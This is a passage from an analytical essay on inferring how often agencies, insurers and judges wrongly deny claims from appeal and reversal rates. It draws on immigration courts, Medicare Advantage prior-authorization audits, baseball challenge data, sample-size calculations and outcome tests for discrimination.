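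Judges in the same court should receive similar cases, because cases are assigned largely arbitrarily. Hausman's comparisons account for the fact that assignment is not perfectly random. He classed judges as harsh if they ordered removal more often than their court's average. In some courts, which judge heard the case changed an immigrant's chance of removal by up to 40 percentage points. On average, the differences between judges were three times as large as those among federal judges deciding whether to send criminals to prison. The gaps can be even wider in asylum cases. *Refugee Roulette* (Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, 2007) found that Colombian applicants in Miami had a 5 percent chance of asylum with one judge and an 88 percent chance with another in the same building.

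If harsh judges wrongly ordered more people removed, and appeals caught the errors, the Board should have reversed those judges more often. Hausman found that neither the Board nor the federal courts did so.

His explanation is that harsh judges also decided cases sooner. Some judges' cases lasted up to two years longer, on average, than those of colleagues in the same court. Immigrants used that time to find a lawyer, raise the fee and apply for relief. Harsh judges more often ordered removal before immigrants had done any of this, and those without lawyers almost never appealed. The judge therefore influenced both the decision and the chance that anyone would review it.

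In a hypothetical example, two judges have identical caseloads. Half of the immigrants with lawyers appeal, as do 2 percent of those without, and the Board reverses 10 percent of the orders it reviews.

| | Patient judge | Hasty judge |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Removal orders, immigrant has a lawyer | 200 | 100 |
| Removal orders, immigrant has no lawyer | 100 | 500 |
| Appeals | 102 | 60 |
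| Reversals | 10 | 6 |
| Reversal rate | 10% | 10% |

A supervisor who looked only at reversal rates would rate the two judges as equally sound, and one who counted reversals would prefer the hasty judge, even though that judge ordered twice as many people removed.

The government appealed less than a tenth as often as immigrants did, but when it did, the Board reversed generous judges more often than harsh ones. The government always has a lawyer, so a judge cannot prevent its appeals by deciding early. The contrast with immigrants' appeals fits Hausman's explanation. It might also arise if the Board shared the harsh judges' view of the law, but the evidence on timing and lawyers makes selection more likely. The study does not show which judges were right, and some of the generous ones may have granted relief too easily.

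The Board's own rules add to the problem. The Board will not overturn a judge's refusal to allow more time unless the immigrant proves that the refusal caused actual harm. Hausman points out that the people who can prove this have usually found a lawyer anyway, so the refusal hurt them least. He proposed that the Board also review a random sample of cases, as Social Security's Appeals Council already does.

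Judges may also anticipate which litigants will appeal. In Hubert's model, this leads unbiased judges to make systematically biased decisions.

Conditions have changed since Hausman's data ended. Eagly (2025) reports that the share of immigrants with pending cases who had a lawyer fell from 47 percent in 2012 to 31 percent in 2024, which left almost 2.9 million people without one. An NPR analysis published by LAist found that the Board sided with the government in 97 percent of its publicly posted cases in 2025, at least 30 percentage points above the average of the past 16 years. Those cases may not be typical of the Board's work, but immigrants and lawyers who see the figure will expect less from an appeal, and many may not file one even if first decisions are getting worse.

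### Who gives up after a refusal

Many people also give up after being refused benefits or insurance claims. Social Security refused about 738,000 people who applied for SSI in 2021, and about 43 percent of them went on to a reconsideration decision. Of those it refused again, about two-thirds went on to a decision at a hearing or above. Claimants were more likely to continue after the second refusal than after the first, even though a second refusal should discourage people.

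One explanation is that the less determined claimants had already dropped out. Another is that the remaining claimants, or their lawyers, knew that claims are more likely to succeed at a hearing. A claimant who looks only at the low success rate of reconsideration may give up too early, although the claimants who gave up might have had weaker claims.

Few Medicare patients appeal when they are denied nursing facility care, though appeals often succeed. Weak claims alone are therefore a poor explanation for the low number of appeals. Patients who didn't appeal may not have known their chances, or may have been too ill to act. Some may have needed to leave the hospital before an appeal could finish, and others may have accepted care at home. The appeal counts are consistent with all of these explanations.

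Some people never get to compare *b* × *v* with *h*. Many of the people Michigan accused of benefit fraud never received notice, so their failure to appeal was not evidence that the findings were sound.

Appeal rates can also change quickly when an earlier stage of review gets worse, so the rate in one period doesn't reliably predict the rate in the next. The Washington Times (2008) reported that the share of deportation cases appealed to the federal courts rose from 8 percent in 2002 to 30 percent in 2007, after the Board sped up its reviews.

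### Estimating each case's chance of appeal

An investigator with individual records can estimate how likely each refused person was to appeal. The usual method is logistic regression, which keeps every estimate between 0 and 1. If *A* is the chance that a given person appeals,

ln(*A*/(1 − *A*)) = α + β*x* + γ*z*

The variable *x* stands for facts about the case, such as the size of the claim, the diagnosis, the applicant's language and the office. The variable *z* is something that made appealing easier or harder for reasons unrelated to the strength of the case. The data determine α, β and γ.

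*x* should contain only information dating from the day of the denial or earlier. Someone who hires a lawyer after the denial may have done so because they had decided to appeal, so including that lawyer would confuse cause and effect. The investigator should then use records held out from the fitting to check that the estimates are calibrated.

A good *z* is a variable that changes the chance of appeal, is as good as randomly assigned, and affects the outcome of an appeal only by changing who brings one. Without it, we can use the model to describe who appeals, but not to separate the effect of how strong a case is from the effect of how easy it is to appeal.

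| Source of variation | How it changes appeals | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Letters explaining appeals, sent to a random group | More people know their rights and chances | Some people will not appeal even with a letter |
| A new deadline | People refused after a known date have less time | Other policies may change at the same time |
| Public holidays within a fixed deadline | Some people lose working days | The effect may be too small to measure |
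| Legal aid that opens in some areas first | Appeals become cheaper and easier | Lawyers also improve the cases |
| Random assignment of a judge who screens appeals | Lenient judges let more appeals through | The method fails if that judge also shapes the evidence |

The assignment of a US immigration judge can't be used in this way, because Hausman found that the judge affects the removal order, the evidence and the chance of finding a lawyer. Canada's Federal Court is more suitable because one judge decides whether a refused refugee has an arguable case and another hears the cases that pass.

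In *Judicial Errors*, Norris (2017) used the near-random assignment of the Canadian judges to estimate how the refugees who failed the screening would have fared. Lenient screening judges let through more cases, including weaker ones, and Norris used the second judge's decisions to measure how quickly the success rate falls as more cases get through. He estimated that about 11,400 cases would have succeeded between 1995 and 2012 if everyone had received a full hearing, compared with 3,700 under the actual system. The estimate relies on a statistical model of how judges err, but the model's ratings of individual judges matched the opinions of refugee lawyers.

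Without such variation, an investigator can compare appeal rates with reversal rates across offices. Waldfogel (1995) made this kind of comparison for trials in *The Selection Hypothesis and the Relationship between Trial and Plaintiff Victory*, and Cui and Wang (2017) note that it works without data on the undecided cases. If people with strong cases appeal first, offices with higher appeal rates should have lower reversal rates. But an office that makes more mistakes may have more appeals and more reversals, which would hide the pattern.

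Sending letters at random avoids this difficulty. Suppose an agency refuses 2,000 people and sends a letter about appeals to a random half. Among the 1,000 who get no letter, 100 appeal and 80 win. Among the 1,000 who get one, 200 appeal and 130 win. The letter produces 100 extra appeals and 50 extra wins, so the people it persuades win about half the time, compared with 80 percent for those who would have appealed anyway. People with stronger cases are more likely to appeal without a letter, but many with good cases do not. The experiment does not show how often the 800 people who got the letter and still did not appeal would have won.

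## Estimating wrongful denials among people who did not appeal

Two agencies can have identical appeal records but treat people very differently. Suppose Agency A and Agency B each issue 1,000 denials. At both, 100 people appeal and 80 win, so the appeal rate is 10 percent and the reversal rate is 80 percent.

| | Agency A | Agency B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful denials | 100 | 600 |
| Wrongly denied people who appeal | 80 | 80 |
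| Sound denials | 900 | 400 |
| Rightly denied people who appeal | 20 | 20 |
| Wrongful denials that nobody appeals | 20 | 520 |

At Agency A, four out of five wrongly denied people appeal, and appeals correct most of the mistakes. At Agency B, fewer than one in seven appeal, and 520 people go without something the rules entitled them to. The wrongful-denial rate is 10 percent at Agency A and 60 percent at Agency B, but an outsider with only the counts of denials, appeals and reversals can't tell the two agencies apart.

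### The range an appeal record allows

Although those counts do not fix the wrongful-denial rate, they do limit it. Assume for now that the appeal body is always right, so every reversal corrects a wrongful denial and every denial it upholds was sound. Let *a* be the appeal rate, *r* the reversal rate and *q* the wrongful share of the denials that nobody appealed. Then

wrongful-denial rate = *a* × *r* + (1 − *a*) × *q*

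If none of the unappealed denials were wrongful, *q* is 0 and the rate is at its floor, *a* × *r*. If all of them were, *q* is 1 and the rate is at its ceiling, *a* × *r* + (1 − *a*). For Agencies A and B, the range is 8 to 98 percent. Its width is always 1 − *a*, the share of denials that nobody appealed, so studying the appeals more closely can't narrow it.

The ceiling falls to the reversal rate, here 80 percent, if we further assume that wrongly denied people are at least as likely to appeal as rightly denied people. Wrongful denials then can't be more common among the unappealed cases than among the appealed ones, so *q* is at most *r*. Putting *r* in place of *q* gives *a* × *r* + (1 − *a*) × *r*, which equals *r*. Both agencies satisfy this assumption, so it doesn't help distinguish them.

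The range is just as wide for real insurers. According to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), insurers refused 4.1 million requests in full or in part that year. Patients and their doctors appealed 11.5 percent of those denials, and insurers overturned 80.7 percent of the appealed denials, at least in part. The wrongful-denial rate was therefore between 9.3 and 97.8 percent. The lower ceiling reduces the upper limit to 80.7 percent, which gives a range of about 380,000 to 3.3 million wrongful denials.

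Where the true rate falls in this range depends on how much more likely wrongly denied people are to appeal. Suppose they are *m* times as likely as rightly denied people. The ratio of wrongful to sound denials is then *m* times as high among appealed cases as among all denials, and rearranging gives

wrongful-denial rate = *r* / (*r* + *m* × (1 − *r*))

For Medicare Advantage in 2024, the wrongful-denial rate is 80.7 percent if wrongly denied patients were as likely to appeal as other denied patients (*m* = 1), 46 percent if they were 5 times as likely, and 29 percent if they were 10 times as likely. The rate reaches its floor when *m* is about 41, because every wrongly denied patient then appeals. If an insurer with these appeal figures claimed a wrongful-denial rate of 12 percent, it would be claiming that wrongly denied patients were 30 times as likely to appeal as the rest.

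Even a large difference in reversal rates may not show which of two systems makes more wrongful denials. Traditional Medicare, which the government runs directly, requires prior authorization for only a few services. According to KFF, 6.4 percent of its denials in 2022 were appealed, and 28.7 percent of those appeals succeeded. In Medicare Advantage, which private plans run, KFF found that 9.9 percent of denials were appealed and 83.2 percent of those appeals succeeded. If unappealed denials were wrong no more often than appealed ones, the wrongful-denial rate was between 1.8 and 28.7 percent in traditional Medicare and between 8.2 and 83.2 percent in Medicare Advantage. Because these ranges overlap, Medicare Advantage may have had the lower rate, even though its denials were overturned on appeal almost three times as often.

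### When the lower ceiling fails

The rate of wrongful denials among people who did not appeal can exceed the reversal rate if whatever causes a wrongful denial also keeps the person from appealing. A patient who is too ill to track down missing records may also be too ill to appeal. In Hausman's study, hasty immigration judges ordered people removed before those people had found lawyers, who file most appeals. An operator that deliberately refused people who seemed unlikely to appeal would have the same effect.

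Suppose Agency C also issues 1,000 denials, faces 100 appeals and loses 80 of them, but 900 of its denials are wrongful. About 9 percent of the applicants it wrongly denied appeal, compared with 20 percent of those it rightly denied. Its wrongful-denial rate is 90 percent, above the supposed ceiling of 80 percent.

Combining figures from different offices can cause the same failure, even if the assumption holds in each office. Suppose the merits of a case don't affect whether a person appeals. A rural office issues 500 denials, 450 of them wrongful, and 4 percent of the people it refuses appeal. A city office issues 500 denials, 50 of them wrongful, and 40 percent appeal. Together the offices face 220 appeals and lose 38. The combined reversal rate is 17 percent, although half of the 1,000 denials are wrongful. Calculated separately, the ceilings are 90 percent for the rural office and 10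 percent for the city office, which average to the correct figure of 50 percent.

An investigator should therefore calculate a ceiling for each office or type of request before combining them. The Medicare Advantage ceiling of 80.7 percent instead combines insurers whose appeal rates ranged from 1.6 to 19.9 percent and whose overturn rates ranged from 51.0 to 95.5 percent. It also combines every kind of service, because Medicare did not collect separate figures.

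### Using outside differences in who appeals

The range narrows if something unrelated to the merits makes some people more likely to appeal. Chen, Li and Mao (2025), in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, work out the method for a similar machine learning problem. Software that predicts whether defendants will return to court can learn only from those whom a judge released. If courts assign defendants to judges at random, every judge sees the same mix of people, but lenient judges release more of them, so more of their outcomes are known. An investigator can use each judge's cases to calculate a floor and a ceiling for the share of all defendants who would return, then keep the highest floor and the lowest ceiling. Chen and colleagues prove that this is the narrowest range possible without stronger assumptions. Their result extends bounds that the economist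 Charles Manski introduced in 1990.

For appeals, the random difference could come from the letter experiment in the previous section, in which an agency sent a letter about appeals to half of the 2,000 people it refused. Among the 1,000 who got no letter, 100 appealed and 80 won, so the wrongful-denial rate is between 8 and 98 percent. Among the 1,000 who got one, 200 appealed and 130 won, so the rate is between 13 and 93 percent. Both groups have the same rate, apart from chance, so it must lie between 13 and 93 percent. If wrongly denied people are at least as likely to appeal as rightly denied people, the upper limit drops to 65 percent, the lower of the two groups' reversal rates.

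A single figure is possible under a much stronger assumption, that the letter persuaded the same proportion of wrongly and rightly denied people. The 100 extra appellants would then be a fair sample of everyone the agency refused, and since 50 of them won, the wrongful-denial rate would be 50 percent. Chen and colleagues warn that such assumptions are often implausible. This one would fail if the letter mainly persuaded people who already suspected a mistake.

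Appeal rates also differ between insurers, but not at random. KFF found that in 2022 patients and doctors appealed 50.4 percent of denials by the insurer Cigna, and that no insurer overturned less than 68.4 percent of appealed denials. Cigna must therefore have overturned at least 34 percent of all its denials. That figure can't be applied to other insurers, which have different members and refuse different requests. It may also be wrong for Cigna, because KFF called the appeal rate an outlier and suggested that the company might have interpreted the reporting rules differently. KFF put Cigna's appeal rate at 18.0 percent the next year.

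### Baseball, where cameras can check every call

In baseball, when the batter doesn't swing, the umpire calls the pitch a strike if it passes through a zone above home plate and a ball if it misses. Since the 2026 season, a major league batter, pitcher or catcher has been able to challenge the call, and a camera system then decides it. According to Baseball Savant's *ABS Dashboard*, the league's own statistics page, each team starts with two challenges and loses one only when a challenge fails.

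*Robot umpires flip 54% of challenged calls in ABS debut* (Blum, 2026, Associated Press) reports that the cameras overturned 54 percent of challenged calls over the season. Three weeks into the season, the rate was also 54 percent, and players had challenged 2.6 percent of ball and strike calls, according to CBS Sports' *How the ABS experiment has worked so far in the majors*. At that point, umpires would have been wrong on 1.4 percent of all calls if every unchallenged call was correct, or on 54 percent if unchallenged calls were wrong as often as challenged ones.

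The true figure must be much closer to the lower bound, since nobody who watches baseball thinks umpires miss half their calls. A team allowed only two failed challenges saves its challenges for calls it thinks are wrong. The league can check the figure directly by comparing umpires' calls with the camera record, even when nobody challenged.

The success rate also depends on who is challenging. In an early count on Baseball Savant, pitchers and catchers won 57 percent of their challenges and batters won 45 percent, although the same umpires made the calls. Catchers may judge pitches better than batters do. But batters challenge strikes and the fielding side challenges balls, so umpires might also make more mistakes on one kind of call than the other.

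### Random re-review of denials

Estimating how often an insurer or benefits agency wrongly denies cases requires someone to decide a sample of them again. In a random re-review, the investigator draws cases at random from a complete list of the denials issued in some period, including any that the operator later reversed. Reviewers then apply the governing rules to each file without knowing whether anyone appealed. The share of sampled cases they would have granted estimates the wrongful-denial rate without any assumption about who appeals.

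Reviewers can save work by examining only the denials that nobody appealed and relying on the appeal body's rulings for the rest. At Agency B, for example, they would find that about 58 percent of the unappealed denials were wrongful, so the overall rate would be 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.58, or about 60 percent. Reviewing some appealed cases as well is usually worth the extra work, because it shows whether the reviewers agree with the appeal body about which denials were wrongful.

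Some regulators already do most of the work needed for this estimate. The HHS Office of Inspector General noted that Medicare's administrators review a sample of each audited insurer's denials to see whether they were appropriate, but do not calculate a rate of inappropriate denials.

### The Inspector General's sample

For its 2022 study of Medicare Advantage, the Inspector General's office re-reviewed a random sample of prior authorization denials. Investigators asked 15 of the largest insurers, which covered nearly 80 percent of members, to list every such denial they had issued from 1 to 7 June 2019. They drew 250 cases and dropped three ineligible ones. They took only 50 cases from the two insurers with the most denials, which had together issued more than 5,000, to avoid burdening them. They took 120 from the nine insurers with the fewest, which had together issued about 2,500. They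 then weighted the results to represent all 12,273 eligible denials.

Experts in Medicare's coverage rules checked each file, and doctors reviewed the cases that depended on medical need. The reviewers concluded that 13.3 percent of the denied requests met Medicare's coverage rules, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 8.9 to 19.3 percent. The central estimate is about 1,600 wrongful denials in one week, or about 85,000 in a year if every week was the same.

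KFF found that patients and doctors appealed 7.5 percent of Medicare Advantage denials in 2019 and that insurers overturned 81.6 percent of the appealed denials. These figures put the wrongful-denial rate between 6.1 and 98.6 percent, or between 6.1 and 81.6 percent with the lower ceiling. The Inspector General's estimate is near the bottom of that range, and even the top of its confidence interval is far below either ceiling. Treating the overturn rate as the wrongful-denial rate would have overstated it about sixfold.

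Despite the low estimate, about four in five wrongful denials were still in place after three months. The wrongful denials that insurers had reversed by then made up only 2.8 percent of all denials. In the sample, insurers reversed every wrongful denial that somebody appealed, so the main obstacle to correcting them was that so few people appealed.

This 2.8 percent also casts doubt on the assumption that every reversal corrects a wrongful denial. KFF's figures imply that insurers overturned 6.1 percent of all their denials on appeal. If the two sources covered the same cases, more than half of the successful appeals would have reversed denials that the Inspector General's reviewers considered sound. Insurers might have overturned those because they received new documents or wanted to avoid a ruling by the independent reviewer.

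But the evidence for this is weak. The confidence interval for the 2.8 percent figure extends to 5.7 percent, which would nearly close the gap. The two sources also seem to count different things. KFF's totals imply about 40,000 denials a week in 2019 across all insurers, while the 15 insurers listed only about 12,500 for the week in June. Part of the difference could come from the kinds of denial the investigators told insurers to leave out.

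### What the 13 percent leaves out

The reviewers worked from the records insurers supplied. If a patient needed a scan but the doctor never sent the notes that proved it, the reviewers would probably have counted the denial as sound, even though the request actually met the rules. The investigators also had no way to check whether insurers had held back relevant records.

The procedure for judging medical need favoured the insurers too. If the first doctor to read a file thought the service was unnecessary and saw no need to consult colleagues, the denial counted as appropriate. If that doctor thought the service was necessary, a panel of three doctors had to agree before the denial could count as wrongful. The first doctor's mistakes were therefore less likely to be checked when they favoured the insurer than when they favoured the patient.

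The 13 percent could also be too high because it counts some requests that insurers refused under their own clinical criteria, such as requiring an x-ray before a CT scan. Medicare's rule for CT scans does not generally require other tests first, so the reviewers found that these requests met the coverage rules. But Medicare's guidance was too vague for the Inspector General to determine whether insurers could add such criteria. A rule that took effect for the 2024 plan year requires insurers to follow traditional Medicare's criteria where those are fully established, which makes similar denials harder to defend today.

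The sample was also too small to estimate separate rates for different services or causes of error, so the overall rate could combine a low rate for most services with a very high rate for a few expensive services.

The investigators also sampled 250 refusals to pay for care that patients had already received, of which 183 were eligible. They estimated that 18.1 percent of these refusals were wrongful because the claims had met the rules. Insurers reversed an estimated third of the wrongful refusals within three months, compared with a fifth of the wrongful prior authorization denials. This might be because hospitals and doctors have billing staff who routinely dispute refusals, but both estimates have wide margins of error, so the difference could be due to chance.

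### Agencies that check their own decisions

An agency's random checks of its own decisions can be less informative, because the agency chooses which decisions to check and what counts as an error. Before notifying claimants, the Social Security Administration checks a random sample of the disability awards its judges make. According to *Rethinking Judicial Review of High Volume Agency Adjudication*, the agency selected 1.4 percent of awards from 2011 to 2015 and found reasons for concern in about one in five of those it selected. Over the same period, the federal courts remanded 43 percent of the cases claimants brought.

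The agency reviewed a random sample of awards, while the courts reviewed only the denials that claimants chose to bring to them. The agency and the courts also used different standards, and neither a remand nor a concern about an award shows that the outcome was wrong. These reviews therefore don't show that judges' denials were twice as likely to be wrong as their awards.

Gelbach and Marcus argue that people with a reason to sue find flawed decisions more efficiently than a random audit does. In fiscal year 2015, the agency's 119 reviewers checked about 4,500 awards and raised concerns about 900, while the courts remanded 8,646 cases. Gelbach and Marcus calculate that the agency would need more than 1,000 extra reviewers to find as many flawed decisions as the courts did, though they acknowledge that the comparison is crude.

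Their argument is persuasive if the aim is to find as many flawed decisions as possible, but it doesn't apply to estimating how common flawed decisions are, which takes only a few hundred files drawn at random.

A random sample is also of little use if reviewers apply a lenient standard. At the Board of Veterans' Appeals, which rules on US veterans' benefits, reviewers check one decision in 20. They record an error only if no reasonable judge could have reached the decision, even when they think it was wrong, so the sample can't show how often the judges are wrong. Gelbach and Marcus suggest that this standard may avoid friction with the judges, who might resent correction by more junior staff. They also report that the review results predict outcomes on appeal very poorly.

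### Why grants belong in the sample

The Inspector General sampled only denials, and Social Security's pre-payment check covers only awards. Either kind of sample can make a system look better or worse than it is. An agency that granted every request would make no wrongful denials, so it would look successful in a review of denials alone, even if many of its awards were wrong. US states avoid this problem in unemployment insurance by auditing random samples of both paid and denied claims.

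Even a low error rate among grants can produce many errors, because most systems grant far more requests than they refuse. Medicare Advantage insurers approved 48.7 million requests in full in 2024. If 1 percent of those failed to meet the rules, there were 487,000 wrongful grants. If the 2019 wrongful denial rate of 13.3 percent still applied to the 4.1 million denials, there were 545,000 wrongful denials. A review of denials alone would then miss nearly half of the errors.

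With figures for both approvals and denials, an investigator can also calculate the chance that a valid request will be denied. In this example, insurers denied 545,000 of about 48.8 million valid requests, or 1.1 percent. An insurer could correctly cite that figure, and a critic could correctly cite the 13.3 percent of denials that were wrongful. The first figure is low because insurers approve most requests.

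Mixing grants with denials and hiding the outcomes also guards against the baseline problem, in which reviewers who see only denials forget what an ordinary request looks like.

### How many files to review

The number of files depends on how precise the estimate has to be. For a simple random sample, if *w* is the expected error rate and *e* is the acceptable margin of error, both as fractions, the number needed for 95 percent confidence is about

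*n* = 3.84 × *w* × (1 − *w*) / *e*²

| Expected error rate | Within 5 points | Within 3 points | Within 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 385 | 1,070 | 9,600 |
| 13% | 175 | 485 | 4,350 |
| 3% | Too imprecise to be useful | 125 | 1,120 |

An investigator who has no estimate of the rate should use the row for 50 percent, which requires the largest sample. The total number of decisions hardly matters, so 485 files give almost the same precision for 4 million denials as for 12,000. A sample that overrepresents some groups, as the Inspector General's did, usually needs more files to estimate the overall rate with the same precision.

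For Medicare Advantage, a sample of about 500 denials would be a reasonable minimum. If the rate of wrongful denials was still about 13 percent, the estimate would be accurate to within 3 percentage points, which is enough to show whether the problem had become much better or worse since 2019. Grants need a larger sample because errors among them are probably rarer. If 1 percent of grants were wrongful, a sample of 250 would contain only two or three wrongful grants. A sample of 1,500 would reduce the margin of error to about half a percentage point.

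Comparisons require larger samples. If 15 percent of one contractor's denials are wrongful and 10 percent of another's, an investigator needs about 680 denials from each to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. A regulator might therefore choose two or three suspect services or contractors in advance instead of trying to rank them all.

Reviewing a larger sample does not correct for reviewers' errors. Halberstam's formula for reviewer error applies here too. If 10 percent of denials are wrongful and reviewers judge 95 percent of cases correctly, the estimate will be 14 percent instead of 10.

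## Inferring how a system weighs its two kinds of error

A random re-review shows how many wrongful denials and wrongful grants a system makes, but not which error it gives more weight to. An agency that makes far more wrongful denials than wrongful grants might be strict, or it might receive many valid requests that are hard to prove. To estimate how heavily the system weighs one error relative to the other, an investigator has to look at the requests it only just granted or only just refused.

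Suppose a system's threshold is 0.6, so its borderline requests have a 60 percent chance of being valid. If it became slightly stricter and refused ten more of them, it would make about six more wrongful denials and four fewer wrongful grants. A system that weighs errors and has settled on this threshold must regard that exchange as even. It therefore treats a wrongful grant as 6/4, or 1.5, times as bad as a wrongful denial. For any threshold *t*, the earlier threshold formula rearranges to

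error-cost ratio = *t* / (1 − *t*)

When the threshold is near the top of the scale, a small change in it changes the ratio a lot. If an investigator knows only that the threshold is between 0.85 and 0.95, the ratio could be anywhere from about 6 to 19.

### Why average error rates mislead

Suppose two offices each receive 1,000 requests and both grant every request that is at least 60 percent likely to be valid.

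| | North office | South office |
|---|---|---|
| Requests 90% likely to be valid | 500 | 0 |
| Requests 70% likely to be valid | 0 | 500 |
| Requests 50% likely to be valid | 100 | 400 |
| Requests 10% likely to be valid | 400 | 100 |
| Denials | 500 | 500 |
| Wrongful denials | 90 (18% of denials) | 210 (42% of denials) |
| Wrongful grants | 50 (10% of grants) | 150 (30% of grants) |

The offices have the same threshold, but South makes more errors of both kinds because more of its requests are close calls. It would therefore seem much stricter to someone who saw only the denials and much laxer to someone who saw only the grants. Economists call this the problem of *inframarginality*. An average error rate includes cases far from the threshold, and their number depends on the caseload.

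The borderline requests are more informative. In both offices, the strongest requests that staff refused were 50 percent likely to be valid. The weakest they granted were 90 percent likely to be valid in North and 70 percent in South. North's threshold could therefore be between 50 and 90 percent, which allows a ratio between 1 and 9. South's could be between 50 and 70 percent, which allows a ratio between 1 and about 2.3.

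The same problem affects the *outcome test*, which the economist Gary Becker proposed for detecting discrimination. Becker reasoned that if a bank's Black borrowers repay their loans more often than its white borrowers, the bank has probably demanded more of Black applicants. Unlike a comparison of approval rates, the test doesn't require the researcher to know every relevant fact that the bank knows about applicants.

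Repayment rates are averages, so they can differ between groups held to the same standard. *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* (Gaebler and Goel, 2024) gives a hypothetical example in which a bank lends to everyone with at least a 50 percent chance of repaying. One group repays 71 percent of its loans and the other 64 percent, so comparing the rates wrongly suggests that the bank held the first group to a higher standard.

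Even approval rates and outcomes together may not be enough to infer how a system weighs its two kinds of error. *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016) describes hypothetical police who search 71 percent of the red drivers they stop and find contraband on 39 percent of those they search. For blue drivers, the figures are 64 and 44 percent. These numbers are consistent with officers searching red drivers when the chance of contraband is at least 30 percent and blue drivers when it is at least 35 percent, which would discriminate against red drivers. They are equally consistent with thresholds of 30 percent for red drivers and 25 percent for blue drivers, which would discriminate against blue drivers.

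Simoiu and colleagues jointly estimated the thresholds and the spread of risk among drivers from 4.5 million traffic stops in North Carolina. Many combinations of the two would fit the data, so they had to assume that a driver's race and the police department each shift the spread of risk in a regular way. The estimated thresholds depend partly on that assumption.

Gaebler and Goel use a less demanding test, inferring a higher threshold for a group only if its approval rate is lower and its approved members also have better outcomes. This rule orders the thresholds correctly if the share of applicants who belong to one of the groups always rises or always falls as applicants get stronger. They found that this condition roughly held in data on lending, law school admissions, bail and policing. Their test showed widespread discrimination in searches of Black and Hispanic people when they applied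 it to 2.8 million police stops in California.

Swapping grants and denials gives a matching test for appeals, which classes an office as stricter if it has both more denials and a higher share of wrongful ones. The two offices above show how the test can fail. If 20 of South's stronger requests had been only 50 percent likely to be valid, South would have refused 520 people, 42 percent of them wrongly. The test would then class South as stricter, although both offices use the same threshold. Gaebler and Goel's condition doesn't hold here because South's requests cluster at middling probabilities of being valid, while most of North's are easy to judge.

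*Bias at the Borderline* (2026) adapts the test to peer review. It has to measure a paper's quality by what happened to the paper later, which may not be what the people choosing papers valued. An investigator who uses reversals to measure wrongful denials has a similar problem.

### What random assignment adds

If an agency assigns cases at random, its adjudicators receive similar caseloads, and the differences between their decisions reveal the borderline cases. Suppose four adjudicators each decide 1,000 requests, 600 of them valid, and investigators later review every request again.

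| Adjudicator | Grants | Wrongful grants | Denials | Wrongful denials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 500 | 40 | 500 | 140 |
| Moderate | 600 | 80 | 400 | 80 |
| Lenient | 700 | 140 | 300 | 40 |
| Inaccurate | 600 | 120 | 400 | 120 |

The moderate adjudicator grants 100 more requests than the strict one, and 60 of those extra grants are valid. If the two judge cases equally well, the extra requests fall between their thresholds, so the strict adjudicator's threshold is at least 0.6 and the moderate one's is at most 0.6. The lenient adjudicator grants a further 100, of which 40 are valid, so the moderate adjudicator's threshold is at least 0.4.

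The moderate adjudicator's error-cost ratio is therefore between 0.67 and 1.5. The strict adjudicator's ratio is at least 1.5 and the lenient one's is at most 0.67, but neither can be bounded on the other side because the office has no one stricter or more lenient to compare them with.

The fourth adjudicator shows why equal skill matters. Moving a threshold reduces one kind of error and increases the other, but this adjudicator makes more of both kinds than the moderate one while granting the same number of requests. The likely explanation is poorer judgement. An investigator who ignored this and compared the inaccurate adjudicator with the strict one would find that only 20 of the 100 extra grants were valid. The inaccurate adjudicator would then seem to have a threshold of 0.2 or less, and so to consider a wrongful denial at least four times as bad as a wrongful grant.

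David Chan, Matthew Gentzkow and Chuan Yu studied this problem in radiologists who diagnose pneumonia from chest X-rays in their 2022 paper, *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill*. Radiologists who diagnosed pneumonia more often also tended to miss more cases, whereas they should have missed fewer if radiologists differed only in how cautious they were. The study estimated that differences in skill could explain 39 percent of the variation in diagnoses. It also found that radiologists considered a missed case worse than a false alarm, and that the less skilled ones sensibly compensated by diagnosing pneumonia on weaker evidence. Similarly, an adjudicator who grants more requests than a colleague may weigh errors in the same way but be less sure of their own judgement.

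Jon Kleinberg and colleagues compared judges with software in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, a 2018 study of bail in New York City. They started with the defendants whom lenient judges had released, whose later behaviour was on record. The software then selected defendants from this group to detain until its detention rate matched that of stricter judges. In one simulation, the software reduced crime by up to 24.7 percent without detaining more people.

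This result suggests that judges were predicting badly, but they may also have been pursuing a goal the software ignored, such as keeping parents with their children. Kleinberg and colleagues call such goals *omitted payoffs*. They checked several and found that the software could also reduce violent crime and racial disparities, but they could not check everything a judge might care about.

An investigator studying appeals can easily overlook payoffs that affect the decisions. Suppose an insurer grants three-day hospital stays that are 50 percent likely to be valid but refuses thirty-day stays that are 70 percent likely to be valid. These decisions make sense if the insurer counts money, because wrongly granting the longer stay costs more, but they look inconsistent if every wrongful grant counts the same. The insurer therefore has no single error-cost ratio that applies to every case, and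 any estimate of one will depend on the mix of short and long stays.

Canay, Mogstad and Mountjoy (2023), in *On the Use of Outcome Tests for Detecting Bias in Decision Making*, prove that the outcome test can fail when decision-makers weigh considerations missing from the researcher's data, even if the researcher knows exactly what happened in borderline cases. The test may miss a real bias or get its direction wrong, even when the missing considerations have nothing to do with the group in question. They show that the test is valid if each decision-maker's cutoff does not vary with anything missing from the data.

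In *What Marginal Outcome Tests Can Tell Us About Racially Biased Decision-Making*, Peter Hull defends a narrower use of the test. The test can show that a decision-maker is not ranking people by an accurate prediction of the outcome that the rules say should matter. For appeals, that would be evidence that the system departs from its stated objective, but not evidence of why.

Comparing adjudicators also reveals nothing about requests they would all decide the same way. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, propose treating experts as correct wherever they agree, and tried this on calls to a child abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. The assumption is reasonable when agreement comes from expertise, but not when it comes from a faulty rule, like the wage averaging in Michigan. De-Arteaga and colleagues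 acknowledge that agreement can come from shared misconceptions.

### Comparing reversals of death sentences

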